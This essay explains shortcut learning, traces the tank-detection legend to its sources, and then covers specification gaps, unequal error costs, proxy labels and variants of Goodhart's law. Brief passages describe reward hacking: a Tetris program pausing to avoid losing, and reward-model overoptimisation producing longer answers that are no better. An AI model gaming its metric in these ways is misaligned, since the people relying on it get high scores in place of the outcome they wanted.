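# The tank-detection story and how AI systems trained on data fail when lives depend on them

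## The tank story and the terms needed to discuss it

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a computer program gets its rule for making decisions from examples instead of from a programmer. Such a program can do very well on the examples its makers collected and then fail at the job they built it for. Teachers of the subject often explain how this happens with a story about tanks.

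*Magical Categories* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives the fullest common version of the story. The US Army wants a neural network, a type of machine-learning program, that can spot camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set until it classifies all of those photographs correctly, then test it on the other half, which it also classifies correctly. They give the network to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

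The story is probably not true, as Gwern Branwen concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* after collecting decades of versions that contradict one another. But the fault the story describes is real, and its few details can illustrate most of the terms used to discuss that fault.

### What training does

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A tank classifier takes a photo and outputs "tank" or "no tank". A label is the right answer for an example, usually attached by a person. The label is separate from the picture. Yudkowsky points out that a 256-by-256-pixel image has 65,536 pixels and no 65,537th bit that marks it as a tank picture.

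Inside a neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, and together they fix which answer comes out for which picture. Training usually starts with these numbers at random, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The training software puts an example through the network, compares the output with the label, computes how far off it was, and shifts the numbers a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. Then it repeats this, many times over. At no point does anybody explain to the network what a tank is. The training metric is the number that the whole procedure improves, and in the story one can take it to be the share of labelled photos that the network gets right. (Engineers mostly use a smoother relative of that share, which they call the loss, because it registers small improvements that do not yet flip an answer.)

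Labelled examples constrain a rule far less than one might expect. If each of a picture's 65,536 pixels is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule answers yes or no for each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. A hundred labelled photos fix the answers for only those hundred pictures. The training procedure determines the remaining answers, so explaining why they would follow the weather means examining that procedure rather than the photos.

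### Tests on the same kind of data and on other data

The hundred photos that the researchers kept back make up a held-out test, which uses examples that were gathered in the same way as the training data but played no part in training. The usual method is to split one collection at random, so that both parts come from the same places, days and cameras. Technical papers call such test data "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". The Pentagon ran an external test, which uses data gathered elsewhere, at another time or by other people. A distribution shift is any change between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a new camera, another season or a different hospital. A good held-out score carries a statistical guarantee only for data from the same source, so the guarantee no longer applies after a shift, though the system may still work.

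Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network can end up with by the tests they pass. One possible rule is a list of special cases, "photo 1 yes, photo 2 no, photo 3 no" and so on, which is perfect on the training photos and useless on any others. This is overfitting. A shortcut does better: it passes the held-out test too, and fails only on data gathered differently. The intended rule passes everywhere. Applied to the tanks, with idealised scores, the scheme looks like this:

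| Rule | 100 training photos | 100 held-out photos | The Pentagon's photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise each photo (overfitting) | all right | chance | chance |
| A cloudy sky means a tank (shortcut) | all right | all right | chance |
| A tank among the trees means a tank (intended) | all right | all right | all right |

People retelling the story sometimes confuse the first two rows. Branwen notes that in some versions the network already fails on the held-out photos. That failure would be overfitting, and the weather would not be needed to explain it.

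Geirhos and colleagues also deliberately produced the middle row in a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been sorting by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures, because the network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller than the stars. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a plain-language account of the work by some of the same researchers, calls position and shape equally valid solutions to the problem as the network received it. There was no reason to expect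 the network to prefer shape, even though shape is the obvious choice to a human.

### Why the held-out photos could not reveal the fault

Every tank picture among the 200 has a cloudy sky, and every forest picture has a sunny one. "Is it cloudy?" and "is there a tank?" therefore have the same answer for all 200 photos. Any score that depends only on the answers must be the same for both rules, whichever hundred photos the researchers hold back and however carefully they shuffle them first. Taking two thousand more photos on the same plan would not have helped. The held-out test in the story did rule out the list of special cases, but it cannot detect a coincidence that runs through the whole collection.

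The same problem can occur without photographs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes it in a puzzle about points joined by lines. The intended rule checks whether two points lie on the same loop, exactly half the loop apart. A much simpler rule, which checks only whether the two points are connected, also gives the right answer on every training example, so nobody could tell from those examples alone which rule a system had learned.

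An external test can separate the rules only if its photos break the coincidence between weather and tanks. If a network responds only to the sky, its score on new photos equals the share in which the sky matches the label, cloudy with a tank or sunny without one. The score is perfect if the match holds in every photo, at chance if it holds in half, and below chance if it holds in fewer. The Pentagon's chance-level result therefore means that weather and tanks were unrelated in its own photos, which the story doesn't point out. If the Pentagon's photographers had also photographed the tanks under grey skies and the empty woods in sunshine, the network would have passed the second test too, even though it detected only the weather.

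*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives a more general version for a simple mathematical model with one reliable feature and one coincidental feature. In its noisy case, training makes the model favor the shortcut when the average correlation between the coincidental feature and the answer exceeds a threshold. The same trained model can then be harmless on one outside dataset and fail on another, depending on that correlation in the test data. It does worse than the reliable rule only where the correlation is below the same threshold, and worse than chance where the correlation is negative.

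Testers therefore have to deliberately break the link between the irrelevant cue and the correct answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots that follow instructions given in words. During training, an irrelevant visual cue appears with a particular task. The ordinary test keeps those pairings. The other test combines the instruction for one task with the cue for another, and the researchers count how often the robot attempts the cue's task. For the tank detector, the equivalent would be a test on photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud.

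### Confounds and shortcuts

The weather in the story is a confound, meaning a feature that goes along with the right answer in the collected data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a confound. Machine learning researchers often use "confound" and "confounder" in this loose sense. In causal statistics, a confounder is more narrowly a common cause of two things that makes them appear linked, which is probably the sense familiar to readers from medicine or economics. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) prefer to reserve the word for this narrower sense.

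Steinmann and colleagues also classify coincidences by their source. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so a bird classifier that relies on the background is using a pattern that exists in the world, even if it is the wrong pattern for the purpose. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the pattern exists only in the collection. The tank photos are of this second kind, because tanks don't cause cloudy weather and a more careful photography schedule would have removed the problem. Scheduling alone would not balance the bird photos, because waterbirds are less common away from water, so someone who wants a balanced collection has to look for birds in unusual settings.

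Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three kinds of definition in use, based on which tests a rule passes and fails, whether the feature has a causal link to the answer, and how easily slight tampering with the input changes the result. The choice of definition can affect whether the tank story counts as an example. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in use it must carry none. Read literally, this excludes the simplest version of the tank story, in which the tank's outline settled the answer in every training photo and the sky added no information. The definition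 fits only if camouflage left some of the outlines in doubt.

Geirhos and colleagues' definition by tests covers both readings. It also suits the evidence, since an outsider can run a test on a finished system. Its weakness is that a shortcut looks exactly like the intended rule until someone runs the right test.

### Two different faults

The training metric in the tank story is mostly sound. The share of photos that a detector gets right is a sensible thing to improve, but the network learned a different rule that scored as well as really detecting tanks would have. People often use the story to illustrate another fault, the specification gap, which the story does not contain. A specification gap is the difference between what a metric measures and the outcome people want. Because the metric leaves out something they care about, a system can score well on it under all conditions and still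 not bring about that outcome.

Animal training supplies an example of each. Branwen mentions dolphins whose trainers rewarded them for bringing in trash from their tank, and who took to making more trash. The trainers wanted a clean tank and paid for pieces of litter, and the dolphins were very good at what earned the payment. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was odd, given how poor a rat's colour vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. Here the experimenters were rewarding the right thing, the correct choice of colour, and the animals met the standard by a rule that stopped working once the experimenters controlled for smell. (This story too has a thin pedigree: its source is something a colleague told one of the researchers in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019.)

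We can tell the faults apart by asking whether better data would fix them. Photos of tanks and of empty forest in all weathers would remove the tank detector's shortcut. More varied pools, trash or dolphins would not have helped the dolphin trainers, who needed to reward something else. A single system can have both faults. A tank detector that looked at tanks rather than clouds might still treat a missed tank and a false alarm as equal errors, even though they are not equal to the soldiers in front of the tank.

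Writers on the subject do not always make this distinction. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" broadly enough to include a game-playing program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, which is a plain case of a faulty metric. This broad usage is reasonable for their purpose of giving a unified view of many failures. But for anyone deciding whether to collect more data or change what the system is trained for, it conflates two problems with different remedies.

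### Kinds of evidence

Branwen objects to retelling the tank story because listeners can't learn from a myth how common or how serious the fault is. That takes other kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can establish. A mathematical argument can show that a fault must follow from certain assumptions, but not whether a given system meets them. In a laboratory experiment, researchers plant the confound themselves, so they know what the shortcut is and can make it stronger or weaker. Steinmann and colleagues point out that controlled comparisons of remedies depend on datasets with planted confounds. The drawback is that the researchers chose the confound, rather than finding one that arose on its own.

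Tests of trained models on military and medical data involve confounds that nobody planted. A researcher can erase the vehicle from every image and measure how much accuracy is left, or test a model at a hospital that did not supply its training data. These tests measure how often a model errs, but not whether its errors injure anyone. Observations of systems in use include the patients, the staff and the time pressure, but many things vary at once, so it is hard to attribute a bad result to one fault. Accident investigations start with the harm and work backwards through the records, often in great detail. They are the best source on how a particular failure killed someone, but a poor one on how often such failures happen, because they begin only after something has gone wrong.

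## Where the tank story comes from and whether it happened

An anecdote can be tested by asking each teller where they heard it. If the Army really paid for a tank detector that detected clouds instead, the trail should lead to a report, or at least to someone who saw it happen. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen traced the story back to the 1960s and found a real project that looked for tanks in aerial photographs and a man who says he brought up the weather from the audience at a talk, but no witness to the failure.

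### The retellings

Most people who tell the story name no source, and the rest usually name another recent teller. In 1994 Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell told it in a review article on neural networks in chemical analysis, and their source was the BBC television programme Horizon. Hugh Cartwright seems to have reused the passage almost word for word in a 2000 book. Also in 1994, Fernando Pereira told a version in an internet digest about computer risks and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened. Branwen, who collected all of these accounts, records no answer.

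The oldest full printed version in the collection dates from 1992. It appears in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do", an article by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus. In their version, the Army photographs a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network passes a test on held-out pictures but fails on a fresh set from the same wood, and somebody eventually notices that the original tank pictures were all taken on a sunny day. The article introduces this as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is another name for neural network research). Hubert Dreyfus told the story in nearly the same words in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year. The book leaves out "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks*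 (2015), and so presents the story as fact. Neither the article nor the book cites a source for it.

Dreyfus's book revises one from 1972 that does not contain the story, so he probably learned it between the two editions. Two people told Branwen they had heard it earlier than that book. One heard it from a lecturer in 1990, and the other, Chris Brew, heard a version in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

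Kaufman thought it pretty likely that someone had made the story up, because even the earliest tellers hedged, listeners enjoy feeling cleverer than the experts, and nobody from such a project had ever come forward. But he had assumed that the work could only have taken place five to ten years before 1992. He withdrew that assumption in 2017, when a reader pointed him to a 1964 paper on finding targets in aerial photographs. An earlier date also makes it less suspicious that nobody came forward, since thirty years is long enough for people to forget a project or die. One proposed source, a collection of data from the Army post Fort Carson, can be ruled out because its final report dates from November 1993, when the story was already in print.

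Versions of the story also differ in almost every detail. Besides the Dreyfus version, Branwen quotes a 2002 lecture at Rice University, a 2006 chapter by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, a 2007 statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg, a 2011 talk by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and a 2012 beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby.

| Teller | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How the fault came out |
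|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | A wood with and without tanks | Sun and shadows | The researchers took more pictures in the same wood |
| Rice lecture | Friendly and enemy tanks, in the 1991 Gulf War | Glamour shots and fuzzy spy photos | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| Hayles | Real tanks and plywood cut-outs | Clouds | A third set of pictures had both in one landscape |
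| Rugg | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine and winter gloom | A demonstration in front of the military |
| Minsky | A forest with and without camouflaged tanks | How dark the film had come out | Within hours, someone found that the two rolls had had different development |
| Whitby | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning and afternoon shadows | The network reported a tank that a sand dune hid completely |

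Even the sun and the clouds change places. The Dreyfuses have the tanks in sunshine, while Yudkowsky has them under cloud.

Contradictions like these do not refute a story, because people garble true events too. Branwen gives more weight to the lack of an original source. A popular account of a real event usually derives from an obscure original that is different but recognisable, and several people searched for years without finding one for the tank story.

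People who tell the story disagree even about what went wrong. In Andrew Ilachinski's 2001 book, the network masters its training pictures but does no better than chance on others. That looks like overfitting, but he blames the time of day, which would be a shortcut. The time of day could explain the failure only if the new pictures came from a different source, and he doesn't say that they did.

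Minsky's talk also includes a story that he could vouch for. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students, using pictures of the scores. Minsky looked through the pictures and noticed that the notes in a bottom corner of the page were enough to tell the two sets apart, because one had single whole notes there and the other usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who checked the data and confirmed it. This story is also an unpublished memory, but Minsky was involved in the events himself and his explanation was checked. He places the tank story only at "one of our research institutions".

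### The tank project at Philco

The paper that Kaufman's reader found describes real work at Philco, an electronics company later known as Philco-Ford. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964) used a two-level procedure to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal recalled the design in the foreword to a 1991 book. The system was built from threshold logic units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs a yes if the sum passes a set level. Each unit in the first layer took its input from a small patch of the picture, and units above combined the first layer's outputs.

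Thomas Harley, Kanal and Randall explained the reasons for this design in a 1968 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). They assumed that a target filled 12 by 25 picture elements, or 300 in all. A rule that weighs each element separately needs 300 weights, but one that also weighs every pair of elements needs about 45,000, and there were too few pictures of enemy equipment to estimate that many. Splitting the target into patches that overlapped by about half kept the number of weights for each unit small. The designers also saw little point in training by repeated correction, arguing that one can calculate the weights directly if all the samples are available at the start. Direct calculation would not have protected them from a confound, because if all the tank pictures had been sunny, it could have given weight to the sunshine just as repeated correction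 could.

The way Kanal and Randall prepared their photographs may have kept their network from relying on brightness. Before classification, they applied an operation called a Laplacian to each photograph and reduced it to black and white. A Laplacian usually replaces each pixel with the difference between that pixel and the average of its neighbours. Brightening the whole picture by the same amount leaves these differences unchanged. Harley (1962), an earlier report written with Kanal and three others and quoted by Branwen, gives the removal of absolute brightness as one effect of the operation. A network that received pictures in this form could hardly have learned that one set was darker than the other.

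It might still have learned about shadows, as the network does in the Dreyfus version, because the edge of a shadow is a difference between neighbouring pixels and so survives the subtraction. But Branwen observes that the photographs in the 1964 paper seem to have been taken in similar, possibly controlled lighting, and from too low an altitude to show clouds.

The intended use would also have quickly exposed a machine that detected only brightness. The machine was meant to screen reconnaissance film for frames that a person should examine. Harley, Kanal and Randall assumed that each frame had a million picture elements and that the machine had to check each element for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, giving six billion chances of a false alarm per frame. They wanted no more than one false alarm in a hundred frames, or one in about 600 billion decisions. A machine that responded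 only to the light would have reported tanks throughout any frame taken in the right weather. Their detection target also applied only to uncamouflaged tanks in plain view, whereas the tanks in most versions of the story are hidden.

Kanal remembered the project as a success. He said the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, and that the money promised for further work then went to a group using optical filters. The 1968 paper, which argues at length against optical methods, is consistent with his account. But Kanal was one of the designers, recalling the project almost thirty years later, and the Army classified the reports that might confirm or contradict him. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure, a second set of photographs or a complaint from the Pentagon. Branwen does find some resemblance to the tank story,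 including in the number of images.

### Fredkin's question

In February 2013 Edward Fredkin, who had founded an image-processing company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he wrote, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how "a random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

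Fredkin reports a suggestion, but he does not write that anybody checked it, that the speaker conceded the point, or that the network later failed. Branwen reasons that Fredkin, who was well connected in a small field, would probably have heard if someone had proved him right, and would have mentioned it in the email. That seems fair, although Fredkin was recalling events from fifty years earlier, and he was writing to someone who had been telling the story in print for years.

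### How a question could have become a fact

Branwen joins these pieces into a history. Kanal and Randall present their early work, Fredkin asks his question, and nobody present can answer it. Someone in the audience likes the point and repeats it, and in the retelling the question becomes a claim that the failure happened. The Philco team might have corrected the rumour with further papers, but the Army has classified their reports and their funding has gone elsewhere. Later tellers know how the story ends but not what led up to it, so they invent the photographs, the second test and the visit from the Pentagon. One version reaches Dreyfus, whose book spreads it around the world.

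Documents support the beginning and end of this chain. The Philco project existed, Kanal described how its publication stopped, and Dreyfus's version was in print by 1992 for others to repeat. We have only Fredkin's word for the talk and the question. Everything between the early 1960s and the tellings that people remember from 1984 and 1990 is conjecture, as is the idea that Fredkin was listening to Kanal or Randall. Fredkin and Dreyfus both put the tanks in sunshine, which slightly favours the idea that Dreyfus's version came from Fredkin, but two unconnected tellers would agree on the weather half the time.

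The link to Philco is shakier than the rest. Fredkin remembered a random net that learned, and two pictures of a field, whereas Kanal's network had a planned layout and statistically calculated weights, and it worked on aerial photographs. A random net is closer to the perceptron, whose middle layer could have random connections. Dobson, in *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences*, reports that researchers at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory used the first perceptron machine to interpret military reconnaissance photographs, among other tasks.

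Branwen argues that any other Army project would have left declassified reports behind, and at least one project did. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005 with the contractor's name removed, describes a program that learned to separate pictures of tanks, aircraft, bridges and road intersections from background. The program started with weights of zero and adjusted them after each wrong answer, repeating the samples until it had learned them all. The project had planned to use CONFLEX I, a learning machine that M. R. Uffelman had described in print in 1962, but the machine's memory failed. None of this shows that Fredkin attended a talk about CONFLEX I or a perceptron. But Philco was not the only group teaching machines to find tanks, and its network's resistance to changes in brightness doesn't show that another group's network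 had the same resistance.

The loss of the question mark is easier to believe because a similar change has been documented recently. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to test whether people would spot the flaw when shown an explanation of its decisions. A year later Evgeniy Nikolaychuk cited that work but described a network that had learned to rely on snow by mistake. Branwen, who noticed the change, attributes it to faulty memory.

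### Whether a modern network would make the same mistake

Branwen also thinks it unlikely that a present-day image classifier would reach its users while responding only to brightness. Engineers commonly standardise pictures before training, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness if the software adjusts each picture separately. (Subtracting one average for the whole collection leaves the dark pictures darker than the rest.) They also train on altered copies of each picture, some shifted or flipped and others brightened or darkened, so that brightness no longer reliably predicts the label. The usual networks for images are designed to detect edges and shapes. And people with only a few hundred photographs normally start from a network that has been trained on a million varied ones and already detects shapes well.

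If these checks missed the fault, a heatmap should reveal it. A heatmap marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, which for a tank detector should be parts of the tank. Ryan Henderson and Rasmus Rothe, who built a tool for making such maps in 2017, cited the tank story as a reason for it. When they covered parts of a tank photograph, hiding the treads affected their classifier's answer but hiding the sky did not. However, theirs was a general-purpose classifier that had not been trained on photographs linking tanks with the weather. An engineer could also test whether the network can outline the tank, since a network that relied only on the brightness of the scene would do no better than guessing.

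These defences work well against the particular fault in the story but less well against other confounds. Brightening and darkening the copies breaks only the link with brightness, and someone has to think of the others. Starting from a network that already detects shapes well does not help when the confound has a shape of its own, as a shadow or a boat does. In a 2017 contest to classify fish from photographs, it was possible to predict the kind of fish from the boat. Gidi Shperber's first network seemed to solve the problem almost at once, but then failed on the contest's own validation pictures.

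Branwen accepts that such things happen but doubts that they are common or serious, citing a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. They trained simpler classifiers on one collection of pictures and tested them on another. One classifier found cars with 57% accuracy in its own collection but only 36% in a second. Branwen takes an optimistic view of the comparisons because accuracy fell but never to nearly zero, so the classifiers had learned something about cars. This is evidence that the tank story isn't typical, because the Pentagon's result was no better than chance. Whether such a drop is tolerable depends on what the classifier is for, and it would be hard to accept in an ambulance.

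### Whether to keep telling it

Branwen would like people to stop telling the story. It gives no idea of how common the fault is, and it is useless to researchers who build tools for finding shortcuts, because they need real failures to test the tools on. It may also make listeners complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys, or that they fail in funny ways that anyone can see by comparing the photographs. Branwen also considers badly chosen objectives a greater danger than biased data.

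Many people who tell the story don't claim it is true. Yudkowsky calls it a parable that "might or might not be fact". Neil Fraser, who put a much-read version online in 1998, wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this didn't matter, because it illustrated the problem perfectly. David Gerhard, in a 2003 technical report, thought it was probably apocryphal but true to a real difficulty. Telling the story as a parable deceives no one, but the caveat gets dropped as the story is retold. Dreyfus co-wrote an article that included a caveat and, within a year, a book that left it out.

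There are better examples. Researchers have documented a confound in a widely used set of military radar images, and Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has described one from his own laboratory in an account that Branwen quotes. His group wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insects. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, and the vials were in boxes sorted by class. The student workers he hired to photograph them took one box at a time, so they photographed each class at a different time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map (a kind of heatmap) showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

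Dietterich's account has nearly everything the tank story lacks: a named researcher admitting his own embarrassing mistake, a reason the confound arose, and the method that exposed it. He gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention testing the classifier on insects photographed elsewhere, so one can't say how badly it would have failed. His remedy was to randomise the order of the photographs, even without knowing what this controls for. If the students had shuffled the vials first, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes and would not have helped the classifier tell them apart.

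Dietterich called it "the oldest mistake in the book", and added that the book's example might be apocryphal. So he knew the tank story, but knowing it had not helped him when the students started on the first box. One case can't settle whether people learn from parables, but it is evidence against the claim that the tank story is a perfect illustration.

The tank story's logic would hold even if no army had ever photographed a tank, so the story can show that the fault is conceivable, even for careful people who hold back half of their data. Proving that it happened would take a witness or a record. Measuring how often it happens would require counting the tank detectors that worked as well as those that didn't, and the story describes only one detector.

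## When the training metric is not the outcome people want

Shuffling the vials would have helped Dietterich's insect classifier, but rearranging the data cannot close a specification gap. The metric may count all errors equally even though some do more harm than others. It may average over so many ordinary cases that the rare ones hardly affect it. Or the labels may record something other than the outcome people want.

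### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose 10,000 people call an emergency line, 100 of them have an emergency, and software decides which calls raise an alarm. A program that never raises an alarm is right about 9,900 callers, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses all 100 emergencies. Another program catches 90 of the emergencies but raises 500 false alarms. Its 510 errors make it 94.9% accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the first program.

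Now let a missed emergency cost 100 and a false alarm 1, in some common unit of harm.

| Program | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises the alarm | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Catches 90 emergencies | 10 | 500 | 94.9% | 1,500 |
| Always raises the alarm | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

On these costs, even a program that raises the alarm for everybody does slightly better than the silent one.

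The costs also determine when an alarm is worth raising. Let p be the probability that a caller has an emergency, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

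If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise the alarm whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is also the threshold that maximises accuracy. The program that never raises the alarm has high accuracy because few callers have more than a 1/2 probability of an emergency.

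This repair is easy because operators only have to lower the threshold, without retraining the software. Engineers can also give misses more weight during training. But the probabilities have to be accurate, so that about two in a hundred of the callers rated at 2% really have an emergency. The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although the five-hundredth of the day may do more harm than the first if no ambulances are left. And somebody has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If the answer is 20 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 1/21, or nearly 5%. Designers of sepsis alarms and emergency-call tools face the same choice.

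### Rare cases in an average

Correct costs don't help much with very rare kinds of emergency. Suppose 5 of the 100 emergencies are heart attacks without chest pain. A program that misses all five and is right about everyone else is 99.95% accurate. Its cost is 500, a third of that of the better program above, yet it helps nobody who has this condition. Training alone is unlikely to fix this, because five examples add little to the total error and give the program little to learn from.

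One remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst. Here it would be zero. But someone has to think of the subgroup first. Small subgroups also give unreliable figures. A program that catches only 55% of these heart attacks in the long run would catch all five in about one test out of twenty.

### Labels that stand in for something else

Often nobody has recorded the thing that matters, so developers train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that takes its place. Suppose the emergency line has no record of who really had an emergency, only of whom the ambulance crews took to hospital. In one district the crews take nine in ten of the people who have an emergency. In another, where the hospital is far away, they take four in ten. (Assume that they never take anyone else.)

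Two callers, one from each district, each have a 2% chance of an emergency. Software that predicts the hospital records perfectly will rate the caller near the hospital at 1.8% and the other at 0.8%. With the threshold at 1/101, it raises the alarm only for the first. Lowering the threshold to 0.8% would add alarms for the second caller, but also for people near the hospital whose real chance of an emergency is 0.9%, below the 1/101 needed to justify an alarm.

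The threshold rule can therefore account for one kind of error being worse than the other, but it can't correct a wrong label. It turns the probability of an emergency into a decision, and this software estimates the probability of something else. Separate thresholds for each district would work, but setting them would require knowing how many emergencies the crews left at home, which isn't in the records. A test in another city might not reveal the problem either, because if that city keeps the same kind of records, the software may predict them just as well.

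### Optimising an incomplete measure

A proxy can correlate with the outcome people want until someone starts using it to make choices. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, each with its own assumption. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others are Manheim and Garrabrant's.

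| Variant | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure equals the goal plus random error | A team drafts basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal changes at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Someone intervenes on the measure or on what connects it to the goal | A teacher changes the grades without teaching anything |
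| Adversarial | Other people with their own goals respond to the measure | People in colonial India supposedly bred cobras for the bounty on dead ones |

The regressional kind of Goodhart's law affects every inexact measure, but it is mild. Tall basketball players are better on average, so choosing by height still helps, though less than the heights suggest. A coach who knows how weakly height predicts ability can allow for this. The extremal kind can do more damage. It overlaps with distribution shift, and Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to prediction outside the sample. In the tank story the Pentagon supplied the unfamiliar photographs, but in extremal cases the search for high scores itself leads to cases unlike the earlier data. It can then be hard to tell whether the metric was wrong or the rule failed on new data.

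The causal kind can arise in training language models, where a program called a reward model scores answers in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

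The harm from selection also depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which makes huge errors extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, a higher score goes with a worse outcome among the top-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

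These results concern measures with errors in them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when a measure is accurate but leaves things out. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the site's total value is the sum of the four. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the score, because diversity and well-being are hard to measure. If the site starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimisation might go like this:

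| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises to its maximum and then falls below where it started. Designers who looked only at the early results would have good reason to continue. In this example the loss stops when diversity reaches zero, because pushing it lower would use up the budget instead of freeing more of it.

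In the general theorem, the total can fall below any chosen level. The theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, and that more of any attribute uses up shared resources. It also assumes that a change that goes far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage, and that the program keeps optimising until the score is as high as it can go. Among all the possible states that are at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest score. From there the program can give up a little of an unmeasured attribute, use the freed resources to increase a measured one, and score higher. The states with the highest scores therefore all have totals below the chosen level.

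This model poorly describes software that only rates callers, because such software doesn't reallocate resources and its training stops well short of any limit. The model better describes an ambulance service that manages everything by its average response time and takes money from whatever that average doesn't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the program leaves every unmeasured attribute as it was, any gain in a suitable score is a real gain, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. People could instead revise the score at regular intervals. That fails if the program may destroy unmeasured things for almost nothing in return, and the only safe course is then to switch it off immediately. If the program gives things up only in exchange for something measured, people can score the attributes they currently care about most and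 revise the list before the program has gone far. This works only if the program changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

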